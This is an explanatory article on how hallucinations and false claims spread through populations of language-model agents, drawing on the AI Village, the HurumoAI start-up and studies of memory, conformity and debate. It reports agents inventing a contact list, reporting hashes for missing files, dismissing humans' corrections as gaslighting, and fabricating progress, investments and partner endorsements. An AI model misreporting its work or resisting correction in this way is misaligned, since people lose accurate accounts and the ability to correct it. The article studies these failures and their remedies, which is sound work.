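# How hallucinations and errors spread through populations of language-model agents

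## What an agent population is and how an error moves through one

An agent population is a set of AI agents that can affect one another through messages or shared material. Each agent is a language model (a program, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, that takes in text and produces text) running in a loop. It reads its input, acts by sending a message or using a software tool, sees the result, and acts again. People use groups of agents for roughly the same reasons they use groups of humans, to divide the labour and catch mistakes. But mistakes can also spread from one agent to another. Language models sometimes state unsupported claims as fact, and other agents can read such a claim, write it down and build on it.

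### A contact list that never existed

One of the clearest cases comes from the AI Village, a group of agents that the research group AI Digest has run since April 2025. Each agent has its own computer and internet access, and the agents talk in a group chat. In May 2025 they set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. For most of the project the team was OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.

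According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create the file and made an empty one with "Mailing-List-Export-93" in its name. All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the list, although humans in the group chat repeatedly told them it had never existed. Opus eventually tried to "rebuild" the list from its own mailbox, which produced a list of the agents themselves and the help desk. Sonnet did much the same and added three venue contacts. It took these attempts for the agents to accept that there had never been a list. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* adds that o3 reported SHA-256 hashes, which are fingerprints calculated from a file's contents, for files that were not there. The page is a timeline that Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarized,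 and it carries a warning about inaccuracies.

The way the agents run partly explains this. Binksmith, in *How the AI Village works*, describes the loop as it stood in 2026; details may have differed a year earlier. At each step, a server sends the model a prompt containing basic information about the agent's situation and tools, followed by the agent's memory, the latest chat messages, and the agent's recent actions and thoughts. This text is the agent's context. The model has no other information except what it learned in training. It replies by choosing an action, such as a click or a chat message. The server carries out the action, takes a screenshot and sends a new prompt.

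A context holds a limited amount of text, so after every 40 actions the software prompts the agent to write a note of anything worth keeping, adds the note to the agent's memory, and starts a new session. When the memory gets too long, the agent rewrites it in shorter form and can easily drop caveats.

Agents in such a set-up can reach one another directly, by message, or indirectly, through a shared environment of files, web pages, code or message boards that several of them can read and change. The contact list began as a claim in a message. Sonnet's empty file then gave it a name that agents could look for.

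### The stages of an error

Separating the episode into stages is useful because a remedy that works at one stage may do nothing at another.

The first is *origin*. In this case, o3 made the error unprompted. Tekofsky suggests in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that o3 tended to make up placeholder data when it got stuck, and that after some compression of its memory it no longer had any record that the data were fake. In other cases, experimenters plant false claims so they can follow them, or instruct an agent to promote a false claim to the rest. Results for errors with one of these origins may not hold for the others.

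*Storage* puts the claim into a memory or a shared file, where it outlasts the conversation that produced it. *Transmission* brings it into another agent's context, but may have no effect. During the same project, Gemini emailed an image for the story to all the other agents, who ignored it. AI Digest says it does not know why some information enters the agents' collective memory and other information does not. The image never reached *adoption*, the point at which a reader asserts a claim or relies on it. *Action* follows when the reader does something because of the claim, such as searching a drive for four days.

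The last stage is *correction*, which can fail even when the right answer is in the chat. In *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich describes a Village search for a hallucinated document in which the agents interpreted the humans' denial as gaslighting. The agents trusted their logs of searching for the document and discussing it, but Kozobarich points out that the logs proved only that the search had happened. The action stage had produced new material that supported the original error, so the stages need not occur in a fixed order.

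### Factual errors and faithfulness errors

A hallucination is a claim that a model states as fact without support in the world or in the evidence it was given. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Cao and Dou, 2026) defines it similarly, as content without reliable supporting evidence. Work on groups of agents needs to separate the two kinds of support. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a claim a factuality error if it contradicts the truth as the task defines it, for instance a reference answer or a verified tool output, and a faithfulness error if it contradicts, or is not supported by, the evidence in the agent's context.

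o3's list was a factual error, since no such list existed. For a faithfulness error, take a later Village project that Tekofsky describes. The agents had built a tool that screens people for benefits and were emailing charities about it. One charity, Heifer International, answered, and it turned the tool down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the rejection in front of it and told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool. Nothing in the email supported that. Claude Opus 4.1, which had received its own rejection and understood it correctly, picked up the claim all the same. Some tens of emails later it was writing that Heifer was deploying the tool globally.

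An agent in a population can also be faithful to its context but wrong about the world if it repeats another agent's false claim. Xie and colleagues count messages from other agents as evidence, so what o3 told Sonnet 3.7 about the list became part of Sonnet's evidence. A checker that compared Sonnet's output only with its context would have let the claim through at first. Once the humans objected, the claim conflicted with part of that context, and the checker could have flagged it.

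*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) follows an older convention in which "intrinsic" hallucinations contradict the input and "extrinsic" ones lack support from external evidence.

### Adoption and false consensus

An agent can mention a claim without adopting it, as when it writes "the humans say there is no 93-person list." Xie and colleagues count an agent as having adopted a false claim if its output passes either of two tests.

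The first is direct entailment, where the output can be true only if the claim is true. The paper's example is an agent that states that a project depends on version 2 of pandas, a data analysis library, when that is the false claim. The second is implicit reliance. The agent may never state the claim, but its conclusion or action would fail if someone removed the claim from the agent's context or negated it. Code that runs only with version 2 of the library would count, even if it never mentions the version. So would Opus's attempt to rebuild the contact list, because it assumes that an original list existed.

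From these tests Xie and colleagues build up a measure for the whole group. Let Xᵢ(t) equal 1 if agent i has adopted the claim in round t and 0 if it has not, where a round is one cycle in which agents read and respond. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that Xᵢ(t) equals 1, which they estimate by repeating the run many times. The coverage of the error among n agents is then the average

S(t) = (s₁(t) + s₂(t) + … + sₙ(t)) / n.

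In a single run, S(t) is the share of agents that hold the claim, so three adopters out of four give 0.75. The group has reached false consensus when S(t) rises above a chosen threshold and stays there for a set number of consecutive rounds. The second condition excludes a claim that many agents pick up and then quickly drop. Researchers choose both the threshold and the number of rounds, so whether a run counts as false consensus depends partly on those choices.

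### How researchers follow a claim

An agent's message usually contains several claims, some true and some not, so researchers begin by splitting it into separate claims. Cao and Dou give the example "The film was released in 2002 and won three awards", which they split into one claim about the release date and one about the awards. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) divides 31,608 agent outputs into 85,022 claims, of which 5,540 (6.5%) were hallucinated and another 2,189 were impossible to verify. Jamshidi and colleagues concede that splitting introduces its own errors, especially where sentences are complex or ambiguous.

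Next comes a test for entailment. A smaller language model reads two texts and estimates the probability that the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Cao and Dou run the test in both directions, which shows how a claim changed on its way through the group as well as whether it survived. Suppose the original claim is "the drive holds a contact list of 93 people". Their five labels would then apply as follows, with sentences made up for illustration:

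| Label | New text entails the original | Original entails the new text | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | Yes | Yes | There is a list of 93 contacts on the drive. |
| Expanded | Yes | No | The drive holds a list of 93 contacts, all of them alumni. |
| Contracted | No | Yes | The drive holds a contact list. |
| Contradicted | Conflicts with it | Not used | There is no contact list on the drive. |
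| Drifted or lost | No | No | The team should invite more people. |

They check for contradiction first, so that a message rejecting the claim is not counted as preserving it. Jamshidi and colleagues instead pair each claim with its closest match in the next agent's output and record whether that agent corrected, weakened, preserved or amplified the error. A claim with no match counts as deleted.

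The last step is to count the agents that hold the claim, but researchers often don't apply their own definitions when they count. Xie and colleagues define adoption by entailment and reliance, but in their experiments on spread they searched the agents' messages for a marker string and filtered out messages that rejected it. To fit their mathematical model, they used a random, meaningless codeword. A string search misses agents that rely on a claim without stating it, and an agent that copies a codeword hasn't accepted anything false. Entailment models also make errors. When Xie and colleagues tested three of them on statements labelled by humans, the models were right between 71% and 83% of the time, so small differences in adoption could easily be due to measurement error.

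Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, avoid the problem by having each agent state whether it accepts the claim, rejects it or is uncertain. They report the share of honest agents, meaning those not instructed to promote the claim, that accept it. This share is easy to count and has a useful baseline, since models asked on their own, with no messages or search results, accepted between 0% and 9.1% of the claims. However, an agent's answer to a direct question doesn't show whether it would act on the claim in later work. Adoption rates from different studies are therefore not interchangeable, even when the studies use the same word.

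### Why experimenters plant errors, and what planting can miss

Xie and colleagues say they plant errors because natural ones occur too irregularly to measure consistently. A planted error has the same wording and enters at the same point in every run, and the experimenters know from the start that it is false. Differences between runs then reflect the group and the randomness of the models, not which mistake happened to occur.

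Researchers can introduce an error in several ways. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) makes a minimal, fluent edit to a text, such as changing a date or a name. A separate judge then compares the group's final answer with a reference answer that the working agents never see. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) intercepts an agent's request to a tool and changes one detail, such as replacing London with Manchester. The agent cannot reject the change and can only notice that the result looks wrong.

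How researchers insert an error can affect how far it spreads. Xie and colleagues put an outdated notice about a data source into the system-level instructions of the first agent, and every agent adopted it in five of the six software frameworks they tried. When they inserted a raw false claim as an ordinary message, it reached the final product in at most 11.7% of tasks in all but one setting. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different claims and measured different outcomes. Still, developers train models to follow system-level instructions, so the agents in the first experiment probably adopted the notice partly because they were following instructions and partly because they accepted it as true.

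Planting an error also changes whose error it is. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) finds that models are much worse at correcting errors in their own output than errors that arrive from outside. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that this blind spot averages 64.5% across fourteen open models. An error in a colleague's message comes from outside the agent reading it, whether or not someone planted it, so planting is a fair way to test readers but a poor way to test how long an agent like o3 will hold on to something it made up itself.

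Making planted errors look more natural may not be enough to close the gap. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), training on artificial multiplication mistakes did not teach models to correct themselves, even though those mistakes covered nearly all the ones the model made on its own. This finding is limited to training and arithmetic, but it suggests that a model's response to an error depends on more than the error's content.

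Agents may also be more likely to adopt natural errors than planted ones, because a natural error can supply something they need for the task. The contact list gave the agents what they most needed, people to invite to an event for 100, whereas a date that an experimenter has shifted by six months doesn't meet a need of that kind.

### From small towns to public networks

Agent populations vary widely in size. Generative Agents, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023, had 25 agents. The AI Village began with four and has grown to 27 by Kozobarich's count. OASIS, a simulator that Yu and colleagues cite, handles a million, and by 2026 there were also public networks for agents, such as Moltbook. Controlled experiments on how errors spread use far smaller groups. Yu and colleagues mostly used six agents, Xie and colleagues three to five, and Jamshidi and colleagues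 chains of two or three. In groups that small, an agent can often read everything the others write, which is impossible on a public network.

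## How memory turns a guess into a remembered fact

An agent's memory is text that it writes in one session and reads in a later one. In the later session, the agent has to trust most of this text because the screenshots, documents and reasoning behind it are usually no longer available.

### The memory cycle

Suppose an agent builds a sign-up form for an event. It submits one test entry, sees a confirmation page and concludes that the form probably works, although it hasn't checked whether the entry reached the sign-up spreadsheet.

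The cycle starts with extraction, when the agent or a separate program picks out what to keep. In the AI Village, the agent does this itself after every 40 actions. An agent that should write "Form probably works, spreadsheet not checked" may instead write "sign-up form tested and working", which is shorter and looks just as useful. Agents can also record something false after learning the truth. Kozobarich describes a Village game in which the agents voted out a player called Claude Code after it had a technical failure. The next day, an administrator confirmed that the failure was real, and the agents acknowledged this, but one of them still recorded in its memory that Claude Code was "falsely claiming platform issues".

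Once a Village agent has summarised its memory, it works from its notes instead of the form or the spreadsheet, so it can't easily restore a detail that the notes left out. According to Kozobarich, agents often notice within a session that something doesn't match and go back to their action logs. But after enough summaries only the conclusion is left, in entries such as "That issue has been resolved" or "I verified before reporting". The second entry may be true, but it omits what the agent checked and how, and an agent in a later session can easily read it as evidence for everything in the report.

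The Village software puts the agent's whole memory into the prompt, but systems with larger stores have to select which memories to retrieve. Generative Agents, the simulated town from 2023, scored each memory on how recent it was, how important a language model had rated it and how relevant it was to the current situation, then added the three scores. None of these scores measures whether the memory is true. Selection can also retrieve only part of what an agent has stored about an event. One agent, Tom, recalled that it was supposed to discuss the local election at a Valentine's Day party but wasn't sure that there was a party.

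Finally, the text re-enters the context alongside the agent's goal and instructions, and the agent may embellish it when answering. In *Generative Agents*, an agent named Isabella correctly remembered that Sam was running for office, but added that he would make an announcement the next day, which they had never discussed. Another agent, Yuriko, said that her neighbour Adam Smith had written *The Wealth of Nations*, apparently because the model had learned about the economist of that name. Park and colleagues found such embellishments more often than wholly invented memories. If the software records an embellished answer, the next extraction can draw on it.

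### How a claim outlives its caveat

Some assumed numbers show how quickly summaries can strip away doubt. Let each summary keep a claim with probability 0.95 and its caveat with probability 0.8. After n summaries the claim survives with probability 0.95ⁿ and the caveat with probability 0.8ⁿ. For five summaries that gives

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77 and 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

If the two losses are independent, there is a 52% chance that the claim reaches the next session without its caveat (0.77 × 0.67), a 25% chance that both reach it, and a 23% chance that the claim is lost. The caveat's chance of surviving falls to 50% after about three summaries, while the claim's falls to 50% after about thirteen.

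Real summaries won't follow these numbers exactly, because a claim and a caveat in the same short sentence will often be kept or dropped together. More importantly, in the model a claim can only be lost over time, whereas an agent that uses a claim keeps writing it down again.

Kozobarich reports that the Village's agents wrote Heifer International's supposed validation of their benefits screener into memory as an essential element of all future outreach. They then had a reason to repeat it in each new email. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that Heifer's teams used the screener to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people and had cut manual screening time by 90%.

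### Repetition at HurumoAI

The journalist Evan Ratliff ran into a similar loop at HurumoAI, a start-up he founded in 2025 with AI agents as co-founders and employees. He documented it in the podcast *Shell Game*. At first the agents could barely remember anything when they moved between email and phone. In a recording played on Masters of Scale's *Can an AI agent be your CEO?*, Ratliff asks Megan, an AI co-founder, whether it is still happy with the company's name, and Megan expresses doubts about a different name, "DataSync". Ratliff's technical adviser, Maty Bohacek, helped build a central memory in the form of a Google document that recorded everything an agent had done and said.

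The new memory reduced forgetting, but it recorded false statements along with true ones. Ratliff explains the consequences on Clearer Thinking's *What happens when your co-workers are AIs?* (2026). When Ratliff asked Kyle, the chief executive agent, to talk about itself, it replied that it had gone to Stanford and worked at two earlier start-ups. None of this was in its prompt. The answer went into Kyle's memory document, Kyle drew on the document the next time someone asked, and the new answer went in too. Ratliff guesses that the document is about 300 pages long.

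Part of Kyle's personality came from a human. Ratliff told Masters of Scale that the original text had Kyle getting up at 6 a.m. and checking the markets, which the agent developed into constant talk of being a "rise and grind" person. So the loop amplified a detail that a human had supplied as well as ones that the agent had made up. Repetition probably drives this. Ratliff doesn't know which parts of the document the software retrieves, but the more often a claim appears in the document, the more likely a retrieved part is to contain it.

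The agents also made up progress. They would phone Ratliff unprompted to describe work they had never done, and one reported user testing with 200 users. *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) adds that Ash, the chief technology officer, reported a 40% gain in mobile performance when no development had been done, and that Kyle claimed a seven-figure investment. In Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*, Ratliff estimates that about 10% of what the agents report is made up, though this is an impression rather than a count.

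Rock-Torcivia writes that a fabrication became a permanent fact in the agent's memory. Ratliff's account of Kyle's biography shows how that could happen. If the documents recorded everything the agents said, an invented test with 200 users would enter the company's history the same way as an invented degree.

Outsiders could also give the agents false memories. On Clearer Thinking, Ratliff says a person could write to Kyle as if the two had once taken a trip together, and Kyle would reply with invented details about where they had eaten.

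### Measuring errors at each stage

Cases like these can't show which step of the cycle produces most of the errors. In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark that tests extraction, updating and question answering separately. They generated 30,073 rounds of conversation between an AI assistant and 20 fictional users whose jobs, health, relationships and tastes change over time. They also annotated 14,948 pieces of information so they could compare what a memory system stored after each session with what it should have stored. A final set of 3,467 questions tests whether the system's memories lead to correct answers.

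The conversations contain 2,648 distractors, which are false details that the assistant mentions and the user doesn't confirm. These matter most for agent populations, where agents can easily leave each other's passing remarks unchallenged. In one of the paper's examples, the assistant mentions the user's supportive friends Linda and Mark. The user replies about Linda and Joseph, but the memory system stores Mark.

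The table gives results for the version with about 160,000 tokens of conversation per user (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one).

| Memory system | Needed memories extracted | Distractors stored | Updates wrong | Updates missed | Answers wrong | Answers missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 43.2% | 0.5% | 74.0% | 19.2% | 27.8% |
| Mem0-Graph | 43.3% | 44.3% | 0.3% | 75.2% | 19.3% | 26.1% |
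| Memobase | 14.6% | 19.2% | 0.6% | 94.3% | 30.0% | 34.7% |
| MemOS | 74.1% | 55.1% | 0.4% | 37.5% | 15.2% | 17.6% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 48.2% | 1.2% | 82.5% | 22.2% | 23.7% |
| Zep | no data | no data | 0.4% | 52.3% | 21.9% | 22.6% |

Extraction is already poor. MemOS captured the most real information but also stored more than half of the distractors. When Chen and colleagues lengthened the conversations to about a million tokens per user with irrelevant material, MemOS stored 71% of the distractors, and the share of needed memories that Mem0 extracted fell from 43% to 3%.

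Chen and colleagues warn against taking reassurance from the low rate of wrong updates, because few memories reached the updating stage. Of the updates that each system made, the share that were wrong ranged from under 1% for MemOS to nearly 10% for Memobase. Missed updates are a much bigger problem. In another of the paper's examples, a user has been promoted to Senior Researcher, but the system still answers "Lead Research Scientist".

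A memory system that stores very little isn't automatically safer. Memobase stored the fewest distractors but gave more wrong answers than any other system. It also missed most of the real information, and the model that wrote the answers (GPT-4o for every system) probably filled some of the gaps by guessing. Ratliff noticed the same tendency at HurumoAI, where agents that failed to find something in their documents often made it up.

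HaluMem is imperfect evidence here because it tests one user with one assistant, not a population, and its distractors are planted. Also, GPT-4o did the scoring, and MemOS, the best performer, shares several authors with the benchmark. The scores are still useful for comparing stages, since extraction and missed updates are weak points for nearly every system in the table.

### Collective false memory

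The distractors in HaluMem are remarks that nobody argues for, but a group can also press a false claim on one of its members. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (Xu, An and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, studies whether such a claim persists once the conversation is gone and only a memory of it remains. It treats this as a version of the Mandela effect, which is named after a false memory, shared by many people, that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s.

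The benchmark, ManBench, has 4,838 multiple-choice questions from 20 existing tasks. They cover history, common misconceptions, general knowledge and specialised subjects. A model first answers each question alone, then sees a discussion in which other speakers argue for a plausible wrong answer. A language model wrote the speakers' arguments under instructions to promote that wrong answer.

The four group conditions combine two kinds of group with two kinds of memory. In the generic group, every speaker argues for the wrong answer. The role-based group follows a script in which one speaker proposes the wrong answer, another invents supporting details, a third agrees, a fourth endorses it as an expert, and the last expresses doubt before accepting it. In the short-term condition, the model answers with the discussion still in its context. In the long-term condition, it first writes an answer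 and a summary of its memory and reasoning, then gets the question again with only the summary.

Xu and colleagues measure the "reality shift rate". Of the questions that a model got right alone, this is the share that it gets wrong after the discussion:

σ = (right alone and wrong after the discussion) / (right alone).

Results for five of the 13 models show how much they differ:

| Model | Generic, short-term | Generic, long-term | Role-based, short-term | Role-based, long-term |
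|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27.4% | 3.0% | 31.0% | 1.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15.5% | 11.3% | 35.2% | 26.6% |
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 36.5% | 56.0% | 33.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 53.3% | 49.4% | 63.7% | 55.6% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 61.7% | 85.1% | 99.5% | 32.1% |

Being accurate on a subject gave the models little protection against the group. On general knowledge they were wrong only 9.4% of the time when answering alone, but in the short-term condition the generic group turned 48.1% of their correct answers into wrong ones. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

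With the generic group, 12 of the 13 models had a lower shift rate in the long-term condition. Xu and colleagues attribute this to memory decay, but no time passes in the experiment and the model gets its own summary back in full. A simpler explanation is that the short-term prompt requires an answer without reasoning, while the long-term procedure has the model write down its reasoning before it answers again.

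The paper's example, a question about how many tails humans have, fits this reading, because the model's answer matched the conclusion in its summary both times. After the generic discussion, the model described the talk of "three tail segments" as speculative in its summary, and it answered correctly that humans have none. After the role-based discussion, it noted in its summary that humans have no visible tail but concluded that the expert testimony strongly supported the three-tail theory, and it then answered "three".

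The role-based long-term column needs caution because, under the paper's definitions, the shift rates of ten of the 13 models conflict with their reported error rates, some by small margins. GPT-5, for example, has a shift rate of 1.7% there, but its reported error rate rises from 17.6% alone to 39.3% in that condition. Even if GPT-5 again missed every question it had missed alone, a 1.7% shift would bring its error rate to only about 19%. The generic results are safer evidence of how well a false claim persists.

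Role-based groups became more persuasive as they grew, but only up to six speakers. With nine or more, the model made fewer errors than it did alone. Xu and colleagues suggest that such a large and well-coordinated group makes the model suspicious. One of their defences, a "source scrutiny" prompt, tries to produce that suspicion by telling the model to look for persuasive roles in the discussion and to treat perfect agreement as a warning sign. The other prompt, "cognitive anchoring", tells it to answer from its own knowledge first and to change its answer only for an exceptionally strong argument.

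For GPT-4o facing the role-based group in the short-term condition, anchoring cut the shift rate from 56.0% to 17.0%, and source scrutiny cut it to 25.2%. In the long-term condition, both cut it from 33.6% to about 15%. *When Agents “Misremember” Collectively* reports an average reduction of 74.40% for its defences, which is higher than any of these reductions. Source scrutiny also has an advantage that it would lack in ordinary work, because it warns the model about the exact kind of manipulation used in the experiment.

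Training is the third defence, but it can make a model too suspicious. The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) Llama 3.1-8B on examples of resisting false arguments, and its shift rate in the role-based short-term condition fell from 99.5% to 18.2%. But when the other speakers argued for the *correct* answer, the fine-tuned model abandoned 38.5% of the answers it had got right alone. Adding examples in which the group gives useful help reduced that figure to 1.1%, and the shift rate against false arguments was 21.5%.

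The prompts also worked on medical questions, where anchoring reduced GPT-4o-mini's shift rate from 42.0% to 15.4% in the same condition. Xu and colleagues note that their defences depend on the model having learned the relevant facts in training. Models do learn anatomy that way, but much of what agents remember concerns their own recent work. Training data can't show whether the Village's 93-person contact list exists or whether HurumoAI ran a user test. The agent has to go back to the original evidence, or someone has to find the false entry and delete it.

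## Why agents accept false claims from one another

An agent has even less evidence for judging another agent's message than for judging its own notes. When o3 announced its list of 93 contacts, Sonnet 3.7 could read the claim but couldn't see o3's screen. Agents in this position often believe what they read, and many will abandon a correct answer of their own.

### Text in the context works as evidence

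Researchers often call it conformity when agents accept one another's false claims, by analogy with people who yield to a group. But Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, found that most of the effect remains without a group. They had six small open models answer multiple-choice questions, inserted six lines asserting a wrong answer, and asked again. Across versions of the test, they varied only the apparent source of the lines.

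| Inserted text | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check, with no answer asserted | 10.3% |
| Wrong answer, no speaker ("The answer is B.") | 66.5% |
| Wrong answer from numbered people | 57.4% |
| Wrong answer from named peers, in conversational wording | 66.8% |
| Wrong answer from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

In a separate test, two of the models lost 98.9% of their correct answers when the lines were called a retrieved reference and 52.0% when they were called an unrelated random string. Hu and Qu suggest that models treat inserted text as evidence and give it more weight when it looks like evidence. The models were also poor at recognising independent sources. Six copies of one line overturned 74.7% of correct answers, compared with 62.7% for six differently named speakers.

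The same tendency to accept what they read helps models when the text is right. Six unattributed lines giving the correct answer led the models to fix 63.1% of their mistakes. An agent that ignored what it read would lose this benefit. These models had at most 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so the percentages are a poor guide to how often larger models change their answers.

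### Training to agree

Many researchers think agents accept false claims because of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree at the expense of accuracy. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) attributes sycophancy largely to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. On this view, the training penalises a model for disagreeing.

*Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026) tested whether training on human feedback makes models accept false claims. It compared models from four families with their base versions, which had learned only to predict the next piece of text. The base models accepted false claims at least as often in 10 of 12 comparisons, so human feedback can't be the main cause and may even make models slightly more resistant. Prediction itself is a more likely cause, because in ordinary writing a passage that gives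 the answer as A three times rarely goes on to give it as B.

Training teaches models to treat some parts of their input differently from others, which greatly affects whether they accept false claims. In the main experiment, three models wrote arguments for a wrong answer, as instructed, and Llama 3.1-8B then read them. It abandoned 75.8% of its correct answers when the arguments came in a user's message, but 98.0% when they came as the output of a software tool. Deliberately weak arguments succeeded 30.3% of the time in a user's message and 99.8% of the time as tool output. Developers who pass one agent's messages to another as tool results may therefore unintentionally make false claims more convincing.

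A statement that everyone agreed also had a large effect. The same arguments overturned 35.8% of correct answers when presented without names or a closing line, and 81.0% when a line was added saying that all three perspectives agreed. One dissenter who argued for the right answer cut the rate by 54 to 73 percentage points.

### Judging a claim without its evidence

An agent that can't check a claim could consider how often the sender has been right before. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this. They gave small models the record of two peers over five earlier rounds, in which one peer was always right and the other always wrong. After training the models to answer with the peers' help, they swapped the peers, so that the reliable one was now wrong.

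When the peers showed their reasoning, accuracy changed by about five points or less. A model that relied on the record should have done much worse, which suggests that the models judged the current messages and mostly ignored the record. They also judged the messages poorly. When both peers were wrong, one model's accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 86.5% to 48.7% with the peers' reasoning and from 73.0% to 5.4% without it.

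### Debate among misinformed agents

The peers in these experiments couldn't respond. Agents in a real discussion might accept fewer false claims, because they can challenge them. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) studied discussions in which no agent intends to deceive or has instructions to promote a claim, but some have read a false passage, as an agent might after a bad web search.

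The MINT dataset has 10,278 false passages for 1,142 questions. The questions cover facts that take several steps to work out, moral judgements, and commonsense sentence completion. For each question, Llama 3.3-70B wrote a plain false statement and then rewrote it in eight styles, such as rumour, satire and propaganda.

Becker and colleagues first gave the passages to single agents running on Llama 3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash or GPT-OSS-120B. A relevant false passage lowered accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points. Irrelevant or empty text usually changed it by no more than 6 points, so extra text alone didn't explain the drop. The passages' style made little difference.

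Each debate involved three copies of one model, and none, one, two or all of them received the plain false statement. The debates used only the 395 questions on which two other models had judged the statement misleading, so the results concern unusually effective misinformation. The agents spoke in a fixed order for three to five turns. The group's answer was then either the result of an anonymous vote on the agents' final answers ("voting") or the last speaker's answer ("consensus").

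### The exposure-matched baseline

A group can appear to resist misinformation without any discussion. Suppose an agent is right with probability 0.8 if it hasn't read the false statement and 0.4 if it has, and that agents make their mistakes independently. A majority vote of two uninformed agents and one misinformed agent is then right with probability

0.8² + 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.4 ≈ 0.77.

The first term covers cases where both uninformed agents are right, and the second covers cases where one of them and the misinformed agent are right. The group is right almost twice as often as the misinformed agent would be alone, even though no agent has corrected another. The probability that the group is right falls to 0.54 with two misinformed agents and 0.35 with three.

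To remove this effect, Becker and colleagues compare each debate with a baseline. They have the same model answer three times independently, show it the false statement in as many of those runs as there were agents who saw it in the debate, and take the majority answer. Any difference in accuracy should then come from the discussion. The table shows the debate's accuracy minus the baseline's, under voting.

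| Model and task | None misinformed | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, facts | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.01 | +0.06 |
| Llama 3.3, moral judgement | +0.01 | −0.07 | +0.21 | +0.11 |
| Llama 3.3, common sense | −0.02 | −0.08 | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| GLM-4.7, facts | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.19 | +0.18 |
| GLM-4.7, moral judgement | −0.01 | −0.07 | +0.21 | +0.24 |
| GLM-4.7, common sense | +0.03 | −0.02 | +0.14 | +0.05 |
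| GPT-OSS, facts | +0.02 | 0.00 | +0.13 | +0.11 |
| GPT-OSS, moral judgement | +0.02 | −0.12 | +0.14 | +0.13 |
| GPT-OSS, common sense | +0.04 | −0.06 | +0.12 | +0.10 |

With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the vote. It often appeared worse, but only two of the nine differences remained significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The evidence is therefore stronger that debate doesn't help here than that it does harm.

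When misinformed agents were the majority, debate raised accuracy by up to 0.24 under voting and 0.29 under consensus. Llama 3.3 benefited less than the other two models. On facts it gained only when all three agents were misinformed, and on common sense it did worse than the vote. Debate probably helps because agents don't always believe what they have read. In groups with one misinformed agent, that agent opened with the intended wrong answer in only 30% to 64% of debates, so even fully misinformed groups probably had some disagreement. After debate, fully misinformed groups were still 0.16 to 0.45 less accurate than one uninformed agent. Debate also used 10,000 to 50,000 tokens per question, compared with 900 to 4,800 for the baseline.

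### Who speaks last

The false answer spread mainly because misinformed agents disagreed with their peers much more often than uninformed agents did, which gave those peers more chances to switch. The misinformed agents weren't especially persuasive. When an uninformed agent disagreed with a misinformed one in the first turn, it switched to that agent's answer by the next turn in 10% to 32% of cases. When it disagreed with another uninformed agent, it switched in 26% to 71% of cases, partly because the other agent was usually right.

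Agents also adopted the misinformed agent's answer more often when it spoke last (24% to 62% of cases) than when it spoke first (at most 17%). The prompt probably contributes, since it contains the group's current solution and an instruction to improve it, which makes the last speaker's answer the starting point for the next turn. Under consensus, the last speaker also decides the result, and debate with one misinformed agent scored 0.15 to 0.20 below the baseline on moral questions.

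Speaking order could easily mislead researchers about how persuasive a misinformed agent is. In an earlier set of debates, Becker and colleagues always had the misinformed agent speak last. With two of the three models, it seemed far more persuasive than its peers on factual questions, but this advantage disappeared once they varied its position.

### A warning and a verifier

As one of two remedies, Becker and colleagues told every agent in its instructions that any extra information "may be unreliable or incorrect" and should be checked against the agent's own knowledge and the task. When all three agents were misinformed, this raised accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and task, by up to 0.18 under voting and 0.28 under consensus. With one misinformed agent, it helped in fewer cases, by 0.06 to 0.10, because the other two agents could often outvote the error.

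The other remedy was a verifier, an extra agent that read the discussion and listed unsupported claims before the vote. It changed between 2% and 25% of the final answers but never raised accuracy, and it lowered accuracy on moral questions by 0.07 for Llama 3.3 and 0.08 for GLM-4.7. Becker and colleagues point out that the verifier's report came after the agents had stated their solutions, too late to affect the discussion.

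### One lying scout among four

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which a listener agent makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it can't observe. Four scripted scouts report on overlapping parts of that world, and one of them lies at a fixed rate about things that affect the decisions. Nobody tells the listener that a scout might be unreliable. It can find out by comparing reports, because a lie will eventually contradict an honest scout's report.

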